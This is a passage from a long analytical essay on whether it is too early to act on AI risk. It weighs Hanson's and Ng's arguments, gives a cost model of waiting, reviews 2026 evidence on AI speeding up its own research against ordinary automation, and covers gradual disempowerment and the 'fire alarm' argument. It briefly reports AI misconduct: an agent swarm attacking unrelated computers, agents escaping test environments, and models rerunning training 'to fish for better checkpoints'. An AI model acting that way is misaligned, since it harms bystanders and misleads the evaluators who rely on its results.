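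The taxi firm's remedy depends on having a different AI to switch to. If every supplier sells copies of the same model, or models with the same training fault, the replacement may fail in the same way. Competition also gives little protection if the rivals' systems cooperate against people. Hanson considers it quite implausible that all advanced AIs would naturally merge into one system, and he may be right, but they might not need to merge to cooperate in this way.

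Events have weakened the claim that losing control of an AI is mainly its owner's problem. In the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computers that had nothing to do with its task. Liability could cover an accident of that size. It works less well for very large ones, because a company with $50 billion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage, and so has too little financial reason to prevent the damage beyond what it can pay for.

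Hanson himself favours preparing early for at least one kind of sudden change. Overcoming Bias' *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance* describes a way for workers to insure themselves against mass automation. A financial firm buys $100 of shares in a global index fund and splits them into two certificates. One becomes the shares if most people lose their jobs to machines within a set period, and the other becomes the shares if they don't. Splitting the shares adds no risk for the firm, because exactly one certificate will pay out. If investors put the chance of mass automation at 5%, a worker might pay around $5 for the first certificate, and an investor around $95 for the second.

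Workers have to buy this insurance before the event, so waiting for clear signs could make it expensive or impossible to get. It also works even if no one knows how the machines will be built. Some precautions against loss of control also have to be in place beforehand and don't depend on knowing the machines' design, including legal protection for whistleblowers and secure backups for power and water systems. Hanson's argument for waiting is weak when applied to these precautions.

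### From Mars to one in 10 million

The most quoted argument that it is too early to worry compares AI risk to overpopulation on Mars. People attribute it to Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain and Coursera. Nobody lives on Mars yet, and if a colony began, its inhabitants would be easy to count and overcrowding would become uncomfortable long before it became deadly. The comparison therefore fits AI only if, as Hanson argues, the problem is distant and would grow slowly and visibly. Stuart Russell has replied that developing advanced AI without safety research is more like sending people to Mars without working out what they will breathe. The settlers would need air as soon as they landed, however slowly the colony grew.

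Ng took a different position in *Existential Risk?*, a letter to readers of his newsletter a week after the 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction. He wrote that he respected signatories such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton but struggled to see how AI could cause human extinction at all. He felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind and planned to talk to people who might explain it to him. Constantin (2026) reports in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that by that December Ng had told a US Senate forum the chance was roughly one in 10 million over a century.

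This estimate is extremely confident. The argument for concern has five steps, and if each had only a 4% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance of all five being true would be about one in 10 million (0.04⁵ ≈ 1/10,000,000). The first two steps are that people can build AI far more capable than themselves and that they may do so soon. Someone who gave each of these a 90% chance would have to give the other three about 0.5% each to get the same result. Several of those steps are open to serious doubt, but it is hard to see what evidence could justify so much certainty about all of them.

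Ng has hardly changed his mind since. *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), published in The Batch, explains why some knowledgeable people hold what he considers extreme views, and gives the commercial motives of AI companies as one reason. In a letter that Machine Learning Times (2026) dates to 8 May, he predicted "no AI jobpocalypse". *Seedance Makes a Splash, Nvidia's AI Guided Designs, Robots Learn to Forge*, an issue of his newsletter, also said that fears of extinction had lost influence. They regained it in September, when Ng told Bloomberg TV that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science".

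An interview he gave in August suggests a more substantial reason for his confidence. NetEase's *吴恩达最新播客* (2026), a Chinese summary, reports that he compared AI to aircraft, which nobody can control perfectly but which engineers have made safe enough. The comparison is fair for most AI products. But aircraft became safe because investigators studied one crash after another, and none of those crashes threatened the rest of the world. The comparison is reassuring about extinction only if AI's worst accidents will also be small enough for people to survive and learn from.

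People whose only objection is that it is too early to act ought to become more concerned as AI improves. Ng said much the same in 2026 as in 2023, despite rapid progress in between, so he is no longer really arguing about timing. Unlike Hanson's argument, which could be right even if the danger is large, Ng's depends on the danger being tiny.

### A small model of the choice

A simple model can show when waiting makes sense. It needs the following quantities.

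- p is the chance that the danger is real.
- L is the loss if nobody does anything about it.
- c is the cost of acting now, and e is the share of the loss that this prevents.
- w is the chance of a clear warning in time, if the danger is real.
- c′ and e′ are the cost and effect of acting after the warning.

Someone who acts now pays c whatever happens, and still suffers the rest of the loss if the danger is real. Someone who waits pays nothing unless a warning comes. The average costs are

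acting now: c + p(1 − e)L

waiting: p[L − w(e′L − c′)]

Acting now is therefore better when

c < p[eL − w(e′L − c′)]

Suppose that L is 1,000 and the danger has a 5% chance of being real. Early action costs 5 and prevents 30% of the loss, while later action costs 10 and prevents 60%. Waiting is then better if the chance of a warning in time is above about 34%. If the danger has a 20% chance of being real, that threshold rises to about 47%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

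The model shows what is right in Hanson's argument. Economists call the benefit of learning something before making a decision the value of information. In the model, people who wait spend money only if the danger shows itself. They then pay twice as much as early action would have cost and prevent twice as much of the loss. A better chance of a warning is also valuable. When p is 5%, raising w from 0.4 to 0.5 saves someone who waits about 3 units on average (0.05 × 0.1 × 590), more than half the cost of early action. That is a good reason to build the tracking system Hanson suggested.

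Hanson's example of the year 1000 is a claim about e, the share of the loss that early work would prevent. If e were only 10%, then at p = 5% early work would be no better than waiting if there were no chance of a warning, and worse if there were any chance. In 2019 Hanson could reasonably think that e was close to zero, because the systems that researchers wanted to make safe didn't exist.

The model's biggest fault is that it assumes people must choose between acting now and acting later. By its logic, people should wait whenever the chance of a warning is above 50%, even if the danger is certain. But a town that expects a flood can build a wall now and still evacuate people when the water rises. The table shows how likely a warning must be before early work stops being worthwhile, first if people must choose and then if they can do both.

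| Chance the danger is real | One course only | Both, but later work makes early work redundant | Both, and later work removes 60% of the loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 5% | 0.34 | 0.67 | Early work is always worthwhile |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.92 | Early work is always worthwhile |

Once people can do both, a good chance of a warning is a much weaker reason to do nothing now. Hanson's argument still has force when the danger is improbable, when early work achieves little, or when the proposed measures are very expensive. If acting now cost 50 instead of 5, it would not be worthwhile at p = 5% under any of the three assumptions. So the model could support spending more on research today but waiting for stronger evidence before a long halt in AI development.

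### Work that cannot start late

The model assumes that people who receive a warning can act on it straight away, which is optimistic because laws can take years to pass. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* notes that ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and that California did not pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, until September 2025. Amodei thinks powerful AI may be one or two years away. If it takes almost three years to require companies to publish information, governments are unlikely to agree on strict rules any faster. International agreements can take decades. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic explosion.

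Technical work may be slow too. The LessWrong reply to Hanson argues that if advanced AI takes N years to build and making it safe takes N + 5, people will have dangerous machines for five years. They might see plenty of warnings in that time, but being able to reproduce a machine's fault doesn't mean knowing how to fix it. The post imagines a decade or two of worsening accidents, after each of which people propose solutions that fail or make the AI less useful. Some countries try to regulate, while others decide that a more capable AI would understand people better and so behave better.

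Early choices also become harder to change. Some designs are probably easier to control than others, and the same post argues that researchers can most easily abandon a dangerous approach when it is still decades from success. Nobody could get the whole world to give it up once working code was on the internet. Companies in 2026 have already built their products, data centres and plans around language models, so it would be very hard to persuade them to start again if someone discovered that language models were an especially dangerous kind of AI.

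But Hanson's point about information also applies here, because people know least about the designs when they can most easily choose between them. A well-meant early campaign could have pushed researchers towards a worse design. Irreversible commitments are therefore unwise, but it is still reasonable to compare the designs early, which takes little effort and would help people choose while they still can.

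### Without the century

In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps several. Researchers usually said 40 or 50 years, but they gave much later dates when asked when most people would lose their jobs. Hanson put more trust in their estimates of how far their own specialities had come in the past 20 years. If a field had covered a tenth of the distance to human ability in that time, it would need another 180 years at the same pace. He added that past experience would stop being relevant if the tools, people and incentives changed.

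AI now writes most of the software at leading AI companies and does a growing share of AI research. Nobody has built a machine that matches humans in every respect, and by one of Hanson's tests that may still be far off. He wanted to see an artificial insect that could survive among predators and parasites in a complicated world, even a simulated one. But a system doesn't need that ability to break into a power company. A comment on *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* also argues that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade that has already seen startling progress than centuries after such progress began. This isn't conclusive, because earlier AI booms impressed people too, but none of them produced machines that did so much of the work of improving themselves.

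Hanson may have since lowered his own estimate. A participant in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, which discusses a later debate, says Hanson seems to expect 50 years or more. That is still far longer than many people inside the leading companies expect.

Several of Hanson's reasons for waiting depended on the long timeline. Money invested at 5% grows by only 28% in five years, which hardly makes up for starting late. The comparison with the year 1000 no longer works either, because researchers can study the systems they are worried about. In the 2019 interview, Hanson said he didn't "have any objection at all" to work on making AI safe in case it resembled the neural networks of the day, provided that human-level AI was likely to arrive that way within 20 years. He also said it was a fine time to deal with concrete problems people already faced, and AI agents that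 break out of test environments are now such a problem. By both standards, a good deal of safety work should be done now.

Other parts of his case don't depend on the date. People will still know more next year than they do now, which is one reason Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 came too early. Whether competition and liability can contain a failure is also separate from when it will happen.

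Hanson doubts that AI poses a special threat to human values. Hanania reports in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson expects artificial life to conquer the Earth eventually, with rulers who are unlikely to be very similar to us. To people who find this terrible, Hanson replies that human descendants would also drift far from today's values, as every generation has from its ancestors'. He thinks anyone who fears such drift should want to slow change in general. The comparison is reasonable for a transition that takes centuries, but much less so for one that takes a decade, because the people who lose control would still be alive to suffer the consequences.

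Hanson also worries about crying wolf. Enthusiasts have been announcing for 50 years that it is time to colonise space, so he expects people to ignore them even when they are finally right. The reply on LessWrong was that serious writers on AI risk had been careful not to name a date. That was a good answer in 2019, but it is weaker after Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Judging by the autumn polls, the public is still listening. But if no catastrophe has happened by 2031, many people may remember the date and forget that Coxon said only that it could happen.

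## Will machines take over most work before superintelligence arrives?

In the same 2019 interview, Robin Hanson told AI Impacts that he would like researchers to track the automation of American jobs as a rough sign of how far AI has come. Many people who aren't worried about superintelligence reason in a similar way. They think machines that could overpower humanity must be a long way off because nearly everyone they know still goes to work.

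On the automation-first view, AI will visibly take over a large share of ordinary work before any system is capable enough to threaten humanity. People who hold this view often add one of two claims. Some say that mass job losses would serve as a warning, so nobody has to do much about superintelligence until the losses start. Others say that job losses deserve concern before loss of control does, because they are more certain.

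Mass automation is a useful warning of superintelligence only if it comes early enough for people to respond. If half of all office jobs disappeared in March and a superintelligence arrived in June, the automation-first view would be correct, but the warning would be useless. The argument that job losses are more certain than superintelligence doesn't depend on which comes first. It is a good reason to help people who lose their jobs, but the most likely loss isn't always the one to worry about most. Many people insure their house against fire, which will probably never happen, but not the phone they will probably drop.

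### Why ordinary work might go first

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody usually builds it first. A machine slightly worse than a superintelligence could still do an enormous amount of paid work, and companies would have strong reasons to use it. Weaker systems would therefore transform the economy before the strongest ones appeared.

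Christiano turned this into a test: he expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it doubled over any one-year period. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, compared with the usual 3% or so. Even a "slow takeoff" would therefore be much faster than normal growth. He argued that a slow takeoff means larger effects sooner, because they begin before superintelligence. Yudkowsky objected to this wording when the two discussed the essay in 2021, since people who expect a slow takeoff usually think the large effects are further in the future.

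Christiano wanted people to plan for powerful AI arriving in a world that was already changing wildly, not to feel reassured. His argument also assumes that companies have time to put the slightly worse machine to work. Most firms would still be negotiating the contract for it if a better one replaced it after four months.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue for the same order on economic grounds in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). From 1988 to 2022, American output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year. They attribute 0.2 percentage points of this to research and development (R&D) paid for by private firms, and about as much again to public R&D. All R&D together then accounts for

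(0.2 + 0.2) / 1.9 ≈ 20%

of the growth. Much of the rest came from giving workers more equipment and buildings. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so AI that can do ordinary jobs has a far bigger market than AI that can only do research.

Erdil and Barnett add that research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, including just one of the five most important. The most important task was following safety procedures with toxic materials. An AI that could do the whole job could probably do most other jobs too, so they expect several disruptive waves of automation, "highly visible to most people", before AI brings explosive growth.

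We can infer from the size of the market where most of the money will come from, but not what will happen first. AI companies both sell their models and use them for their own research. Medical science is also a poor guide to AI research, which doesn't involve handling tissue samples and happens almost entirely on computers. A company can speed up its research a great deal without automating every part of it.

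When Patel interviewed Erdil in 2025, Erdil thought it would take about 30 years to automate literally everything that people do remotely. But AI could take over most remote work many years before it could do the last few tasks.

In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2020), Hanson and Keller Scholl looked for signs of an automation revolution in 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. Twenty-five features of the jobs explained about 55% of the variation in automation, and the same features mattered throughout the period, so Hanson and Scholl saw no sign that a new kind of automation had begun. Jobs that became more automated did not tend to lose workers or pay. The data end before language models became useful, so they don't show what AI is doing now. But they suggest that job numbers may be a poor warning sign, because machines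 took over more and more tasks for 20 years without any clear effect on employment.

### Why AI research might go first

The obstacles that slow the spread of AI elsewhere hardly affect the companies that develop it. Their staff work on computers all day, and the worst result of a mistake is usually a failed experiment.

A simple formula shows how much this could matter. If AI does a share f of the tasks s times as fast, and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole speeds up by a factor of

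1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose that AI works ten times as fast as people everywhere. In a laboratory where it does 90% of the work, the result is

1 / (0.1 + 0.09) ≈ 5.3

and in an economy where it does half of the work, the result is

1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8

Even infinitely fast AI would raise these figures only to 10 and 2, because people would still be doing the rest.

The gap is wider than the difference between 1.8 and 5.3, because the laboratory's gain leads to further gains more quickly. An economy that becomes 1.8 times as productive makes a one-time gain equal to about 30 years of growth at 2% a year. A laboratory that works 5.3 times as fast gets its next model sooner, and that model can do more of the work, faster. The larger economy would also reinvest some of its gains, as Erdil and Barnett emphasise, but building a factory takes longer than training a model.

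*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which superintelligence arrives while most people still have their jobs. A fictional company speeds up its own research on algorithms by 50% in early 2026 and about 50-fold by September 2027. Junior programmers have trouble finding work in the meantime.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, had argued in *Against GDP as a metric* (2020) that people could, and probably would, lose the ability to prevent a catastrophe before economic growth sped up. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts what people produce for sale, plus some things governments and households provide. A model that a company uses only for its own research has no sale price, and its effects may not appear in GDP until a product comes out. Power can also shift without much effect on output, as when Spain overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires while world production barely changed. In Astral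 Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander jokes that GDP would be a fine measure if someone could put a dollar value on whatever AIs build for themselves after wiping out humanity.

Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 also expected machines to outperform people at every task decades before machines took over every occupation. Question wording probably explains much of that gap, but the order is still the opposite of what the automation-first view implies.

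### How much scarce chips would slow research

The laboratory figure of 5.3 doesn't account for the computing power, or "compute", that researchers need to test their ideas. If researchers became 5.3 times as fast but had the same number of chips, their experiments would wait in a queue.

How much this matters depends on whether better thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

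progress in software ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute fixed, making researchers 5.3 times as fast speeds up progress by 5.3^0.55, or about 2.5 times.

Erdil and Barnett suspect that compute may be an even tighter limit. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, a shortage of one input eventually stops progress, however much there is of the other. For labour and capital in American manufacturing, it is about 0.7. The table's last column uses that value for AI research, with equal weight on labour and compute.

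| Speed of researchers | Progress if compute is no limit | Greenblatt's formula | Elasticity of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 times as fast | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 times as fast | 100 | 12.6 | 3.7 |
| Infinitely fast | Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.0 |

Scarce compute could therefore remove most of the laboratory's lead over the economy's figure of 1.8. If the figures in the last column are right, an intelligence explosion inside a data centre would soon stall. Developers would then need many more chips, and so more factories and power stations. Building these would give automation in the rest of the economy time to catch up.

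Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that there is no good estimate of this elasticity for AI research, so nobody knows whether the last column is right. Manufacturing is a loose comparison, because a clever researcher can often learn the same thing from a smaller experiment, while a car worker can't make the same door with less steel.

### What happened to AI research in 2026

These are some of the main measures of AI research and ordinary work.

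| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models | 1 (March 2024 to October 2025) | About 2 (the year to October 2026) |
| Yearly fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss | 0.022 (2022 to early 2026) | 0.156 (since February 2026) |
| Freelance projects that the best AI agent completes to a professional standard | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| Growth in American output per hour | 1.9% a year (1988 to 2022) | 2.1% (the year to the third quarter of 2026) |
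| Employees' share of American income | At least half in every year since 1929 | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) |

AI's most striking results came in mathematics. On 26 October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof but complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it relied on. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November. Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. This algebraic relative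 of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s.

It would have been hard to predict that machines would prove such theorems before they replaced accountants. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because computers can check proofs and no experiments are needed. Proving theorems is also only part of a mathematician's work. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accept that AI can solve major problems but say the real goal is understanding. Universities still employ mathematicians, so even in the field where AI has advanced furthest, employment would have been a poor guide to what it could do.

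The best evidence about AI research itself comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, whose researchers spent 11 weeks examining data from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. This estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

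Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help most in choosing between the columns of the compute table.

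Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers, and Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. A model's ability depends on the compute used to train it and on the efficiency of its algorithms. If only efficiency speeds up, it has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using 2 to 3.
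2. Researchers need compute for their experiments as well as their own time. If the two matter equally, researchers have to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. The easiest ideas go first, so after several months at the faster pace the necessary speed-up is higher still, perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as fast, but such estimates are suspect. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

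By the formula above, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if AI has taken over at least 90% of what used to fill researchers' time, however fast the AI works. If the true speed-up is fourfold, the minimum is 75%.

Tadepalli's explanation requires a smaller speedup from AI. He argues that a company whose researchers become faster has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and that counting those chips cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below half. Under Greenblatt's formula, researchers must become 7.4 times as fast to triple the pace of software progress if compute for experiments has grown no faster than before, but only 4.2 times as fast if the company has also doubled that compute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's explanation concerns the chips used to test ideas.

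Evidence about code also points to a smaller speed-up. Anthropic reported that its code output had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa of METR, whose colleagues don't all agree with him, reasons that if coding had been half of the job and researchers could neither speed up nor skip the other half, code output could at most have doubled. Either the other work got faster too, or researchers are now writing a lot of code that wasn't worth writing before. On one set of assumptions that fits the figures, they are getting about 2.75 times as much done.

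OpenAI's evidence is about pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of this loss for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did before.

The loss record shows that OpenAI's pretraining sped up, but it is weak evidence that AI caused the speedup. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. The record fits this explanation quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years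 apart, so there was a lot of catching up to do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of what models can do show no similar break.

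AI still can't do this research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a training method. Their results were compared with those of a method that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made their methods look better, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

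METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new evaluations. Its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

These failures are evidence against the idea that AI will soon do AI research without people. They are consistent with the acceleration at Anthropic, because a researcher who chooses the question, notices when a result is too good to be true and leaves the rest to AI could work several times as fast, even though the AI would fail without the researcher. Epoch AI's test covered one invention and two models that newer ones have already replaced, so its findings could soon be out of date.

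### What happened to ordinary work

AI improved at ordinary computer work as much as at any research task. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 succeeded on about 40%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%, so Fable 5.2 alone accounts for roughly half of the rise.

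Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own staff followed a similar course. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that AI failed every task when a colleague first tried to hand over his job in February. By October the best models averaged 65% on a larger set of tasks. In November Hong put Fable 5.2 at 82%, still short of Epoch's standard for employees. An employer can't replace someone with software that does four fifths of a good job, at least if finding and fixing the other fifth takes most of the day.

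National statistics show little sign of all this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that growth in output per hour was at the low end of its range for the past two years and almost the same as the average from 1988 to 2022. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, but Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes the latest upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment driven by AI infrastructure. Building data centres adds to output whether or not the AI they run replaces workers.

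Workers' falling share of income looks more like evidence of automation, but most of the fall probably has other causes, such as high profits. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which pay and benefits make up less than half of national income. Machines that did people's work would have this effect, because the income would go to their owners. But the share has been declining gradually for decades, and output per hour hasn't jumped, as it should have if AI were replacing workers on a large scale.

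Studies of individual workers also reach different results. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found practically no effect of chatbots on pay or hours. The two findings are compatible, because employers can stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss anyone, and the effect on total employment is small at first. Both studies came before the agents of 2026.

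*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a 2026 study, suggests another reason why jobs have lasted. It followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The developers doubled the number of code changes they proposed, and the firm reversed no larger a share of these than before. With the same increase in speed, the firm could have kept its old output with half as many developers. It chose to produce more software instead, and other employers may do the same for as long as there is useful work left to do.

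### Research is ahead so far

The evidence from 2026 favours the view that AI speeds up its own development before it takes over most work. Progress at one leading developer has roughly doubled in pace, while American productivity is growing at about the same rate as it has for a generation. The world economy is also growing far more slowly than the 19% a year that Christiano's test requires. Christiano could still be right, because the strongest systems don't exist yet and the economy could accelerate before they do. But AI research has already sped up while economic growth has not, which is a reason not to rely on the economy changing first.

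This is less decisive than it sounds, because METR measured how fast models improve, while the productivity figures reflect how far employers have changed what they do. AI isn't clearly less capable at ordinary computer work than at research. An agent that can finish two fifths of freelance projects to a professional standard may be closer to replacing a freelancer than Epoch AI's two models were to replacing a researcher. At the moment, research differs from the rest of the economy mostly in how quickly it puts AI to use.

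The automation-first view could still be right that machines will take over most work before superintelligence arrives. For that to happen, scarce compute or the parts of research that depend on judgement would have to hold AI development back for many years while employers caught up. Erdil and Barnett may be right that a shortage of chips will do this. In the evidence so far, though, progress has sped up despite the shortage, and nobody outside Anthropic and METR has seen the analysis of how long the speedup can last.

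If AI takes over computer work within a few years and superintelligence arrives at about the same time, people will see many job losses first but have little time to learn from them. Physical work could take longer to automate because it needs robots as well as software. Roofers, nurses and cooks might therefore be as busy as ever when the first superintelligence appears, and people who were waiting for machines to take over most work would not yet have seen that happen.

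### Losing control one job at a time

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that job losses could themselves be the danger, rather than just come before it, and that people could lose control permanently without any AI system seizing it.

Governments, companies and culture serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs staff. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, these institutions have less reason to care what people want. Personal income tax and payroll taxes bring in more than four fifths of the American government's revenue. If wages disappeared, the government would have to rely mainly on taxes from the owners of AI, and it would have good reason to listen to them first. Rulers of some oil-rich countries are already in a similar position and can ignore much of the population.

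Each change makes the next one easier. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend more on lobbying, officials can leave more decisions to AI, and voters who get their news and advice from AI may not notice what they have lost. People might see this happening and still be unable to stop it, because any firm or country that kept humans in charge of everything would fall behind its competitors. Every AI system involved could be doing exactly what its owner had asked. This kind of catastrophe therefore doesn't depend on the premise about wrong goals, and good alignment research wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

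One objection is that people can have power without working. Pensioners don't work, but politicians court them because they vote and own property. If citizens keep their votes and hold shares in the companies that own the machines, they can live on the income and elect governments that protect it. They would also have capable AI advisers that could warn them about the trap Kulveit and colleagues describe and help them avoid it. Norway has earned a fortune from oil since the 1970s and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world.

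This objection shows that disempowerment isn't inevitable, but its examples are less comforting than they seem. Pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and many of those workers are their children or expect to retire themselves. Norway was a stable democracy with strong unions before it found oil, so its people already had the power to decide who would get the money. Countries that found oil under a dictator have mostly done much worse. People who want to keep their influence after automation would be wise to secure votes, shares and legal rights while a strike would still hurt employers and governments.

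## Would there be a warning in time?

Job losses may come too late to warn anyone about superintelligence, but another warning might come sooner. Anyone who prefers to wait is relying on a good chance (w in the model of waiting) that a clear warning will come while people can still act on it. Somebody has to notice the warning early enough, and enough people have to agree on what it means. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people won't agree until it is too late. He based much of his argument on a psychology experiment about smoke.

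### The smoke-filled room

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) had male students fill in a questionnaire in a small waiting room. After a few minutes, the experimenters began blowing white smoke through a vent in the wall. They watched through a one-way mirror and ended the experiment after six minutes if nobody had reported the smoke, which by then filled the room.

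| Who was in the room | Who reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% of students |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% of students |
| Three students, with no actors | At least one student in 38% of groups |

If three students had each acted as they would have alone, at least one would have reported the smoke in

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

of groups. The groups were also slow. Half of the students who were alone reported the smoke within about two minutes of noticing it, but only one of the 24 students in groups of three did so within four minutes.

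FORRT's *Bystander Effect* gives Latané and Darley's two explanations. People in a group feel less responsible because somebody else might act, and they are less willing to act when those around them seem calm. Each student glanced at the others, saw no alarm, and kept his own face calm, which misled the others. Students who hadn't reported the smoke later said they had taken it for steam or air-conditioning vapour, or, in two cases, for a truth gas.

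Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving socially acceptable. In a passage reprinted in *What's a fire alarm for?*, he points out that smoke from under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. But when an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. He thinks advanced AI has no equivalent. People who say they will act once it is clearly close have not agreed on any event that would show this, and are unlikely to agree on one later.

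He adds that even inventors can be badly wrong about what they are about to build. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but he oversaw the first one in 1942.

The unsigned explainer *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes fire alarms from warning shots, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. A fire alarm would be an achievement that people had widely agreed to treat as a sign of human-level AI. The explainer's example is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI models reached that standard in 2025, but this didn't settle the argument about how close superintelligence is. Earlier milestones in chess, Go and the Turing test hadn't settled it either.

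Latané and Darley's smoke experiment is good evidence of how people react to an ambiguous danger, but it can't show that the danger is real. There was no fire, so the students who stayed in their seats were right, although they had no good way of knowing it. People can put up with alarms that are nearly always false because leaving a building takes only a few minutes. Halting AI development would be a far greater sacrifice, so it is reasonable to ask for better evidence first.

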